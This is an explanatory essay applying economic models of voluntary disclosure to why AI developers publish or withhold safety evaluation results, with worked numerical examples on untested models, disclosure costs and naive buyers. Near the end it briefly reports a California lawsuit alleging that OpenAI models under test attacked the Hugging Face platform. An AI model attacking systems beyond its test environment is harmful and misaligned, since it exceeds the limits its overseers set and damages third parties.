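# Why AI developers can stay silent about safety: untested models, disclosure costs and naive buyers

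## Why silence about safety should count as bad news

Voluntary disclosure occurs when a seller releases information that it could lawfully keep private. Economists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly in markets such as food, restaurants and company shares. They usually start from a result called *unraveling*. If a seller can prove the quality of its product at no cost, and buyers know this, buyers should assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality. Every seller except the worst will then disclose.

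Companies that build AI models face this choice whenever they release one. They test for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, but publish the results for only some models and some risks. If the unraveling result applied to them in full, a buyer could treat every missing test result as a bad one.

### The unraveling argument

Two papers from 1981 contain the standard versions of this argument. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) starts from the "lemons problem". If buyers cannot tell good items from bad ones, all items sell at the same price, so sellers of bad items have a reason to keep buyers uninformed. Grossman asked what changes when sellers can make statements that buyers can check. In the paper's example, buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may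 say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". For the same reason, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Suppose safety quality, x, runs from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, so the average is 50. If a developer publishes x, buyers value the model at x. If it stays silent, they value the model at the average x of all models whose developers stay silent. Each developer wants the highest possible valuation.

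Suppose that only developers with models above 50 publish. The other models score between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so buyers value each of them at 25. A developer whose model scores 40 gets 25 by staying silent and 40 by publishing, so it publishes, as does every other developer with a score between 25 and 50. The remaining unpublished scores lie between 0 and 25, so buyers now value each of those models at 12.5. A developer with a score of 20 was better off silent when silence was worth 25, but now it publishes its poor result so that buyers don't take its model for a worse one. The value of silence then falls to 6.25 and then to about 3.1. After six rounds, only developers with scores below 0.8 stay silent.

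Buyers can work through all these rounds of reasoning before any developer discloses anything. Grossman stresses that they need no past experience with the seller, and they don't need rival sellers to compare either. Grossman was most interested in new products with a single maker, where buyers know least, and found that even a monopolist cannot gain by staying silent.

The process cannot stop halfway. Silence earns every developer the same valuation, while publishing earns x, so developers stay silent when x is below some threshold T. With x spread evenly, the average x among silent developers is T/2. A developer with x just under T gets T/2 by staying silent and almost T by publishing, so it publishes, and the threshold falls. The threshold stops falling only when T = T/2, which means T = 0.

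The argument does not depend on an even spread. The average of any group is lower than its best member unless all the members are identical, so the best of the silent sellers gains by speaking. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the general proof and illustrates it with student grades between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, a silent student has an expected grade of 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather reveal theirs too.

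Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with an argument about averages. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. Because he can always reveal everything, he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average across all the data the salesman might have held. If the buyer's estimate is never too low and is right on average, it is never too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

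Milgrom had to rule out one odd outcome, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. This outcome is formally stable, since neither could do better by changing course alone. Milgrom excludes it because it requires a buyer who would disregard even precise evidence about the purchase.

### Conditions for the result

Real sellers keep quiet more often than this. Most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, as Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, point out, and universities tend to publicize the rankings in which they do well. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, list eight assumptions behind the unraveling result and call several of them strong. For AI developers the important conditions are these:

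- The seller has the information, and buyers know that it does.
- The seller can disclose the information in a form that buyers can check, at no cost.
- All buyers prefer higher quality and will pay for it.
- Buyers draw the right inference from silence.

The condition about what buyers know is hard to meet. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows, but a customer reading about a new AI model rarely can.

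### Who the buyers are

"Buyers" here means everyone whose opinion of a model matters to its developer. They include consumers who pay for chatbots, firms that build products on models, investors in the developer, and governments, which both buy and regulate models. Regulators fit the theory well enough, since Milgrom's decision-maker can be a regulator as easily as a shopper. For a regulator, the "price" is something like permission to operate or lighter supervision. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note that regulators, researchers and companies deploying models increasingly use published evaluations as evidence of how AI systems behave.

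These buyers may not all want more safety, though it seems safe to assume that users want more of the qualities they feel directly. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which people could hand a task to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who could see accuracy scores avoided the poor systems at high rates. But accuracy affected the participants' own results, whereas much of the harm from a model that helps someone build a weapon would fall on people who never used it. A user may not pay extra to prevent that harm, and some users may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Governments have more reason to care, and so do investors who worry about lawsuits.

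Differences of this kind alone can stop unraveling. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and buyers weigh them differently, a firm may keep its quality private even if disclosure is free and the quality is high. Dranove and Jin explain that better-informed buyers can make price competition fiercer, which hurts both high- and low-quality firms.

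Buyers also need to know roughly how quality varies across the market. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking because the news could reduce demand for every brand. Even a maker whose cigarettes were less harmful than the rest would have had this reason to stay silent. An AI developer whose model did least badly on a frightening test might stay silent for the same reason.

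### Safety evaluations and system cards

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or behaves harmfully, for example by deceiving its users. Developers usually report the results in a *system card* (also called a model card), a document published with the model that describes its abilities and risks.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original template had room for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers have since filled the gap in their own ways, some at length. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than two hundred pages, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 to forty. Most cards contain much less about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards and found technical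 categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

A card covers many risks, whereas x is a single number. The argument still applies to each risk separately, because Milgrom's salesman also has many pieces of data and reveals everything that matters to the purchase. If a developer publishes the results of its hacking tests but leaves out those of its biological tests, skeptical buyers should assume the worst only about the biological results.

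Long cards complicate this because few buyers will read two hundred pages. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows as many of the most favourable pieces as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. So even fully rational buyers can end up with a selective card. Erlei and colleagues warn that developers can curate voluntary model cards in this way, and add that silence is profitable without enforceable rules.

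### Verifiable results and mere assertions

A seller's silence is bad news only when a good seller could have offered proof. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own statement as disclosure only if someone else can verify it, and Grossman gives an example of a claim that can be verified and one that can't. A diamond seller can state the weight of a stone, and anyone with a scale can check it. A doctor can say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can check that, partly because nobody has defined "best". A bad doctor can make the same boast as a good one, so patients learn nothing from hearing it or from not hearing it.

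A developer's own safety result is more credible than a mere boast, but outsiders can't easily check it. The result is often a number from a test that the developer describes in some detail, and truth-in-advertising laws give companies a reason to withhold bad results rather than invent good ones. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published evaluation.

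It can be hard for customers to match published test results to the model they use. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are product lines, but customers use dated versions that the card does not list. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Contracts may also prevent customers from repeating a test themselves, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or that a lawyer could read that way. One person did the scoring, so small differences between companies are uncertain. The scores of zero are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one.

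Outside evaluators could make a developer's safety results easier to verify. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses assessors who work inside a developer and see material that the public does not. One option is to let the developer correct factual errors and ask for the removal of sensitive details, while the assessors keep editorial control of the report. But if the public hears nothing about the review, outsiders cannot judge its scope, quality or conclusions and still have to trust the developer.

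### Where the argument is weakest for AI

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers may be reluctant to share stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. If all the theorem's conditions held, withholding these results would gain developers nothing, because buyers would assume that the safeguards were inadequate anyway. Withholding them can benefit developers when a condition fails, and three failures are especially plausible for AI. First, buyers may not know whether the developer ran the test, a possibility that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye modelled in 1985. Second, publishing may be costly for reasons other than its effect on buyers' opinion of the model, as in Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model. Grossman had already warned that the theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly. Third, buyers may be naive and think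 no less of a model when its developer stays silent.

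## Buyers who cannot tell an untested model from one that failed

If a system card contains no result for a biological-weapons test, a customer cannot tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this kind of doubt is enough to stop unraveling. Dye was explaining why company managers withhold earnings forecasts. Releasing a forecast changes the share price but not future earnings, so the wish to keep secrets from competitors cannot be the reason. One of Dye's explanations was that investors do not know whether the manager has any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further.

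### How the model works

Each developer has tested its model with probability q, whatever the model's true quality. Buyers know q, but they don't know which developers have tested. A developer with a result can publish it truthfully at no cost or stay silent. A developer without a result can only stay silent, because it cannot prove that it has not run the test.

Take 1,000 developers and q = 0.75, with safety quality x again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 250 developers that have not tested must stay silent. Suppose buyers start by valuing silent developers' models at 50, the overall average. Half of the 750 tested developers have results below 50, so they stay silent too. The silent group now contains 250 untested models with an average of 50 and 375 tested ones with an average of 25, so its average is 35. Developers with results between 35 and 50 therefore publish, and the average falls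 to about 33.4. It then settles at 33.3 instead of falling to zero, because the untested developers cannot leave the silent group.

The general formula follows from the make-up of that group. If tested developers publish only results above a threshold T, the silent group consists of untested developers (a share 1−q of all developers, with an average quality of 50) and tested developers that are hiding a result (a share q·T/100, with an average of T/2). Buyers' estimate of a silent developer's model is the weighted average of the two:

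Estimate on silence = [(1−q)·50 + q·(T/100)·(T/2)] / [(1−q) + q·(T/100)]

A developer whose result is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it T, and silence, which earns it this estimate. Setting the estimate equal to T and rearranging gives

(1−q)·(50 − T) = q·T²/200

This is the special case, for evenly spread values, of an equation that Jung and Kwon derived for any distribution. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) restates the general equation. The left side is what untested developers lose because buyers suspect them of hiding something. The right side is what developers who are hiding something gain because buyers think they may be untested. The two sides are equal because buyers are right on average, so one group can gain only at the other's expense.

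Solving for T gives

T = 100·√(1−q) / (1+√(1−q))

The share of all developers that stay silent is √(1−q).

With q = 0.75, √(1−q) is 0.5, so T is 33.3 and half of all developers are silent. Of the 500 silent developers, 250 have not tested and 250 are hiding a result. Buyers value all 500 models at 33.3, although the untested models average 50 and those with hidden results average 16.7.

With q = 0.99, T falls to 9.1. Only 100 of the 1,000 developers are silent, and 90 of them are hiding a result. The table shows the values in between.

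| Probability of having tested (q) | Threshold and value of silence (T) | Share of developers silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46.4 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

T falls as q rises because fewer untested developers remain to pull up the average of the silent group. A developer with a result of 30 can hide among the untested when q is 0.75, but it publishes when q is 0.9 because silence is then worth only 24. The number of hidden results, however, rises until q reaches 0.75, when a quarter of all developers are hiding a result, and then declines. Hidden results can therefore become more common for a while as testing starts to spread.

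T also stays below the mean of 50, however few developers have tested. If tested developers hid every result below 50, the silent group would include untested developers, who average 50, and tested developers, who average less, so the group's average would be below 50. A developer with a result just below 50 would then do better to publish. T is also the lowest value that silence can have for a given q, as Smith shows, and as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also show. Adding a developer below the silent group's average lowers that average and adding one above it raises it, so the average is lowest when the group includes every tested developer below it and none above it. With q = 0.75, the average would be 35 if developers hid only results below 20, and also 35 if they hid everything below 50.

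### What outsiders can infer

In this model, a good reputation gives a developer no extra reason to publish. If buyers know that one company's models always score between 50 and 100, and q = 0.75, the company's threshold rises to 66.7, but its chance of staying silent is still one half. Smith proves a similar result for normally distributed quality, where neither the average nor the spread affects how often firms disclose. Some accounting researchers argue that profitable firms disclose more because they have better news, but Smith points out that the theory gives little support for this if investors already know which firms are profitable.

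Bad news from other sources can lead developers to publish results they had withheld. Suppose outside researchers show that no model of a certain type scores above 40. With q = 0.75, the value of silence for these models drops from 33.3 to 13.3. A developer that had withheld a result of 20 now publishes it to show that its model is not as bad as buyers fear. Jung and Kwon noted that such a disclosure can reveal that the manager had withheld the information earlier. An AI developer might answer that it ran the test only after the bad news came out, and outsiders could not judge this without knowing the date of the test.

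Timing matters even without outside news. *Not Only What but also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) extended Dye's model to two results that may each arrive early or late. It found that if a developer ends up publishing only one of the two, buyers value the developer more highly when that result came out late, even though waiting might seem to suggest that it has something to hide. Buyers wonder whether the developer is hiding the other result, which would have to be worse than their current estimate, so their estimate rises when they can rule out one of the ways it could be hidden. Late publication rules out the case in which the developer had the other result from the start and it was good enough to publish then but is not good enough now. Developers that add safety results weeks after a release could benefit from the same inference, but only if buyers believe that tests really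 do finish at unpredictable times.

This analysis requires buyers to know q. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that Dye assumed they do without explaining how they find out. They suggest that investors can infer q from the share price after silence, because each value of q implies a different price. AI models have no market price for safety, but buyers could instead infer q from the share of developers that stay silent. If half of comparable developers publish nothing about a risk, the formula implies q = 0.75, and if 80% publish nothing, q = 0.36. The calculation is valid only if uncertainty about testing is the only reason they stay silent. If some developers stay silent because publishing is costly, it will understate how many have tested.

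### Choosing whether to test

Dye treated q as fixed, but developers decide for themselves which tests to run. If nobody can see that decision, a developer that tests can disclose x when it is above T, and otherwise stay silent and get T. A developer that doesn't test always gets T. The average gain from testing is therefore (100−T)²/200, or 22.2 when q is 0.75.

If the test is free, every developer will run it, since the result can only help. Buyers can work this out, so they treat every silent developer as one with a bad result, and unraveling follows. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) used this reasoning to show that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical. If the authorities can enforce mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a silent seller has no result, so they value its product at the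 average of 50. Testing would also bring 50 on average but could bring much less, so a developer that dislikes risk will prefer not to test.

Running a test costs k, and publishing its result costs c. Without a duty to disclose, a developer tests if k is less than the gain from testing, which depends on how many other developers test. The gain is 12.5 if nobody else does, 22.2 if three-quarters do and 41.3 if 99% do, because staying silent becomes worse for a developer as testing spreads. A test that costs 20 may therefore be standard in one market and absent from another with the same kinds of developers and buyers.

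With a duty to disclose, the average gain in this example is zero, so no developer will pay anything for a test. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a milder effect in a richer model. Firms in their model set a price after learning how risky their product is, so a test result has some value to them even if they must publish it. They still test less under a duty to disclose, because they can no longer hide bad results and buyers are no longer suspicious of firms that don't test.

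Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule can be better for society. With a duty to disclose, buyers see all existing results, including the bad ones, and do not wrongly suspect untested products. A voluntary rule leads firms to run more tests, some of which show that a product is safe, so people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided.

This defence of voluntary disclosure seems weaker for dangerous AI abilities than for ordinary products. Developers publish the results of the extra tests only when they are favourable, but the main reason to test whether a model can help build a weapon is to find out if it can. The extra tests would still be useful if developers fixed the problems they found but did not disclose. Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out this benefit, because firms in it choose how much care to take before they learn how harmful the product is.

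Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had earlier reached a more favourable view of mandatory disclosure. Shavell distinguished information that only predicts an object's value from information that can raise it. Sellers who may stay silent have too much incentive to acquire information. In the running example, buyers' valuations average 50 whatever developers do, so the 22.2 that a developer gains by testing comes from other developers. If the result doesn't change how anyone builds or uses the model, the money spent on the test is wasted. Safety results are often useful, however, because a developer can retrain a model and a customer can restrict what it is allowed to do.

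These results change if developers have a good idea of a model's quality before they test it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers are probably in this position, because they have used a model for weeks before a formal evaluation starts. If the developers who expect bad results are the ones who skip the test, untested models will be worse than average. Polinsky and Shavell note that buyers would then treat the failure to test as a bad sign. In the running example, an untested model would be worth less than 50 even under a duty to disclose, which would give developers with promising models a reason to test after all.

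Developers also choose which test to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied a seller who starts without information and can pay for a test of its own choosing. They found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that raising the standard for a pass could give buyers more information. A developer's statement that its model stayed below some danger level is a pass/fail result, and buyers learn little from it if the level is easy to stay below.

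Escudé (2023), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, also let the sender choose what to learn, but allowed it to misreport its findings to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the sender gains nothing by deceiving the receiver and influences the receiver only by choosing not to learn certain facts. If a developer behaved this way, an outsider who checked every number it published would find no errors.

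### Penalties for hiding a result

A government can enforce a duty to disclose only if it can sometimes discover that a firm had a result to disclose. But punishing the firms it catches may not lead to more disclosure. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers, in proportion to how much they overpaid, if an investigator later finds that the seller withheld information. In a wide range of cases, higher damages led the seller to disclose less often.

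This happens because buyers expect some of the damages, so they will pay more for a silent seller's product. In the running example with q = 0.75, suppose a hiding developer pays back half of the overpayment on average, including the cases where nobody catches it. The value of silence then rises from 33.3 to 38.7. A developer with a result of 36 would have published it before, but now prefers to hide it and risk the damages.

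The effect depends on who receives the money and how the law sets the amount. If the penalty were a fixed fine paid to the government, buyers would not pay more for a silent developer's model. The fine would make hiding less attractive, and the threshold would fall.

### Evidence from experiments and markets

*Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (King and Wallin, 1991) and *Information management and valuation* (Dickhaut, Ledyard and colleagues, 2003) report experiments that introduced this uncertainty into laboratory markets. In both, according to a review by Jin and colleagues, one participant owns an asset and decides whether to disclose its quality, and several others then bid for it in an auction. When Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey ran a market of this kind in 1989 with sellers who always knew the quality, prices and quality levels both unraveled as the theory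 predicts.

King and Wallin added the possibility that the seller does not know the asset's quality. Dickhaut and colleagues also included sellers who know only part of the relevant information and messages that reveal only part of it. Their version is closer to the position of an AI developer, which may have run some of the tests that matter and may publish only some of the results. They were also interested in "sanitized" disclosure, in which a seller reports good news and omits the rest, and in the difference between naive and sophisticated bidders.

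Jin and colleagues doubt that auctions are a good test of disclosure theory, because people in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, can bid too much or too little for reasons unrelated to the seller's silence. A high price for an asset of undisclosed quality may mean that bidders thought the seller was uninformed, or only that they were eager to win. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment without an auction, but their senders always have the information, so the experiment does not test Dye's model.

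Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, studied the same uncertainty in a market with two competing firms, each of which learns about demand only with some probability. Their theory also predicts selective disclosure, but each firm discloses to a rival that is deciding how to compete, so their experiment is weaker evidence of how customers interpret silence.

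Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers at real companies issue forecasts of bad news. In Dye's model, managers care only about the short-term share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if bad news comes out late. The same motives could lead an AI developer to publish a result below T, so a poor result in a system card is not evidence that the developer has published everything.

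### Which AI evaluations fit

Smith suggests using Dye's model where disclosure costs little and investors cannot tell whether a firm has a result. Clinical trials are a good example because they take a long time and outsiders do not know when the results will arrive. Earnings are a poor example because a company almost always knows something about its earnings.

Long, expensive or new AI evaluations fit this standard best. A study in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help can take months and requires people with special skills. A developer may release a model before such a study is finished, or may never commission one. The same is true of a test for a recently described risk. Outsiders could reasonably put q at 0.5 or lower for tests like these, and a silent developer would then lose less than ten points compared with an average model.

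The disclosure model fits standard evaluations badly. Large developers can run automated question sets on biology or hacking in hours, and they need to know how often a model refuses harmful requests to train it, so it is hard to believe that a large developer has no such results. If buyers put q at 0.99, a silent developer's model is worth 9.1, and buyers who assume that the developer is hiding something will be right nine times out of ten. When a large developer stays silent about a standard test, it is more likely that publishing is costly or that buyers do not draw the right conclusion from silence.

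Whether buyers can tell an untested model from one that failed depends partly on the developer's size and history. A company with ten employees may not have run a test that a company with thousands runs routinely. If a developer published a hacking result for each of its last three models but leaves it out for the fourth, buyers have good reason to think it ran the test again. They can then infer more from its silence than from the silence of a developer that has never published such a result.

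Some doubt can remain even with a standard test, because a developer may have tested an early version of a model but not the one it released.

### If outsiders could see that a test was run

If buyers had proof that a developer had run a test, it could no longer pass as untested, even if the result stayed secret. Buyers would know that q = 1 for that developer, and the ordinary unraveling argument would apply. If outsiders could see every test, buyers would also know which developers had not tested and would not suspect them of hiding a bad result. In the example with q = 0.75, buyers would then value untested models at 50 instead of 33.3, and the developers hiding bad results would lose the 16.7 points they gain on average from being mistaken for untested ones.

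Developers are unlikely to supply this proof. Those with bad results do not want anyone to know that they tested. Developers that have not tested would like to prove it, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, because a private auditor cannot reliably establish that a firm lacks a piece of information. Polinsky and Shavell add that a government is better able to do this because it can demand documents and question people under oath.

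A developer could instead announce a test before running it, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials. But with q = 0.75, a developer can expect an average valuation of 55.6 if it tests in secret and only 50 if it announces the test. The proof would therefore have to come from someone else, such as an outside assessor who lists the tests that took place, or from a rule that applies to every developer.

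Visible testing, like a duty to disclose, gives a developer less reason to look for bad results, because it can no longer hide them. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarizes two earlier papers on this subject. Gentzkow and Kamenica found in 2017 that when the audience can see what evidence a sender gathers, a duty to disclose it does not change the possible outcomes. Henry found in 2009 that a sender may do more research when nobody can see how much it does, to offset the suspicion that it reports selectively.

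A duty to run the test would solve this problem. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose the results, since the disclosure rule could no longer discourage them from testing. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every test that matters. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products withstand an open flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, especially for newly discovered risks, where outsiders already find it hardest to know whether a developer has run a test.

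## When publishing a result costs the developer something

Even if everyone knew that a developer had run a test, the developer might keep the result private because publishing is costly. Verrecchia's 1983 model adds such a cost. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, course slides on Verrecchia's paper, explains that Verrecchia wanted to reconcile the unraveling result with evidence that managers withhold information. Boyan Jovanovic had published a related model in 1982.

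### How a cost stops unraveling

Suppose all 1,000 developers in the running example have tested their models, and buyers know this. Publishing costs each developer c, in the same points as buyers' valuations. A developer with result x gets x − c if it publishes and the silent group's average result if it doesn't. It therefore publishes only if the result would raise buyers' opinion of its model by more than c.

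If c = 10 and buyers start by valuing silent developers' models at 50, only developers with results above 60 publish. The silent group then averages 30, so developers above 40 publish too. That lowers the average to 20 and the threshold to 30, and the threshold keeps falling, to 25 and then 22.5. Each drop is half the size of the one before, so the threshold settles at 20. The 200 developers below it stay silent, and buyers value their models at 10. A developer with a result of exactly 20 gets 10 whether it publishes or not.

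Smith gives the condition for any distribution:

T − c = average x among models below T

With x spread evenly, the average below T is T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c.

If c is 16.7, T is 33.3. The threshold was the same under uncertain testing when q was 0.75, but buyers in that case valued a silent developer's model at 33.3. With a disclosure cost, they value it at 16.7, because the silent group contains no untested models to raise the average.

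Once c reaches 50, no developer publishes. Publishing would leave a developer with a perfect score with 100 − 50 = 50, the same as it gets if it stays silent along with everyone else. This cutoff exists only because scores stop at 100. Verrecchia used a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so some managers disclose however high the cost is.

Buyers in this model interpret silence correctly. With c = 10, they value silent developers' models at 10, which is the true average for those models. But they can't tell the silent models apart. Zhu notes that a withheld result may be bad, or may be good but not good enough to justify the cost. A developer with a result of 18 accepts a valuation of 10 because proving its score would leave it with only 8. A developer with a result of 3 also stays silent and is valued seven points above its result.

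The threshold also depends on how much buyers can learn from a test. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains a later result of Verrecchia's, that more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it does a firm more harm. Suppose the best possible result on a rough safety test raises buyers' estimate only to 75, and the worst lowers it only to 25. With c = 10, 40% of developers stay silent instead of 20%, and nobody publishes once c reaches 25. Developers may therefore leave crude tests of a new risk unreported, even if publishing them costs no more than publishing a standard score.

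Disclosure costs can also explain delays. Zhu points out that a cost may shrink as information ages, which lowers the threshold for publishing. If c falls from 16.7 to 10 in the months after a release, developers with results between 20 and 33.3 will publish late. These late results are worse than those published with the model.

### Who bears the cost

Buyers' valuations still average 50, so developers as a group gain nothing from publishing. With c = 10, 800 of them publish and lose 10 points each, and the average developer ends up with 42. Only the 400 with results above 60 do better than they would if everybody stayed silent. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer to commit, before seeing its results, to never disclosing any.

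Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, and that the government should therefore subsidize sales without disclosure instead of making disclosure mandatory. Jovanovic advised caution because the results seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality.

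If a published result leads a company to restrict a dangerous AI model, people who never bought the model benefit. Society may well gain more from publication than the developer loses, even though the developer would rather avoid the loss. Smith makes a similar point about information that helps competitors, since what a firm loses by disclosing it may be someone else's gain.

### Buyers who care little about safety

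So far, each extra point of perceived safety has been worth one point to the developer. Suppose it is worth v instead. Publishing a result of x now brings in v·x − c, and silence brings in v·T/2. The threshold becomes T = 2c/v, which depends only on the effective cost, c/v. The table keeps c at 10.

| Value to the developer of one point of perceived safety (v) | Effective cost (c/v) | Share of developers silent |
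|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.2 or less | 50 or more | 100% |

If one buyer in five pays the full value of safety and the other four pay nothing for it, v is 0.2 and every developer stays silent. A modest cost of publishing can therefore stop all disclosure when most buyers don't care about the risk. A government could raise v by making its own purchases, or a developer's permission to operate, depend on the result.

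Indifferent buyers are easy to confuse with naive ones, since a silent developer loses little with either. An indifferent buyer may understand that a silent developer's model is probably worse than average and buy it anyway. A naive buyer would pay less for an unsafe model but doesn't realize that silence suggests the model is unsafe. Explaining what silence means could therefore change only the naive buyer's decision.

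### What publishing can cost

*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Smith considers disclosure costs the more likely explanation for silence in company reporting when managers clearly have the information. American firms, for example, often redact contracts they must file with the securities regulator. Some withhold the earnings of individual divisions that appear in their internal accounts, and managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates.

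For safety results, c covers only the extra work of publication, such as repeating a rough internal test to a standard that outsiders will accept, or paying someone to check it. The cost of running the original test is counted separately, as k.

Even the full price of automated tests is modest. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its tests of hacking ability cost about $10 a run on average and always less than $60. A reliable estimate costs more because it requires many tasks, each repeated many times. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents' general abilities, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models, or roughly $4,400 per model. Sums like these might deter a small developer that gives its model away, but they can hardly explain why a leading company leaves out a standard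 result.

Legal liability could be a much larger cost, because a published result can show that a developer knew about a danger before the harm occurred. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and that the models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face from there. The state also points to OpenAI's public assurances that it kept such testing under strict control. The suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A developer's lawyers could conclude that alarming and reassuring results are both risky to publish.

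The case concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so it is only indirect evidence about how publishing results can hurt a developer. Keeping a result private also offers limited protection, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. Still, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that reporting risks could increase liability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that developers without legal protection may suppress information about risks.

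Verrecchia's basic model has a fixed cost c, an assumption that Smith notes economists often criticize. Liability probably costs more when the result is bad. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 20 for the worst possible result to zero for a perfect one. It still averages 10 across all models, but the threshold rises from 20 to 28.6 because the cost is now higher for the developers who were already least inclined to publish.

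The law can also make silence costly. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, studied firms that risk a lawsuit if they withhold unfavourable information. They found that this risk crowds out positive disclosures. Firms with bad news have more reason to disclose it, so silence becomes a better sign and firms with good news have less need to pay for disclosure. Marinovic and Varas concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to inform investors, especially when the information is proprietary. In the running example, if every silent developer expects to lose 4 points in penalties and c is 10, the threshold falls from 20 to 12.

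Developers also worry about their reputation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that keeping assessors' findings private limits reputational and legal risks, and may make developers more willing to admit assessors. But damage to the tested model's reputation doesn't belong in c, because the theory already counts it as a lower valuation. A developer that withholds a result because it would make the model look unsafe therefore hasn't identified a disclosure cost, though lost sales of its other products would be one.

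Another drawback is that publishing too much detail about risks can help someone misuse a model, as Jackson and colleagues warn. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer says it aims to inform governments about models with critical unmitigated risks. It may include evaluation results, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The framework does not commit the developer to publishing evaluation reports.

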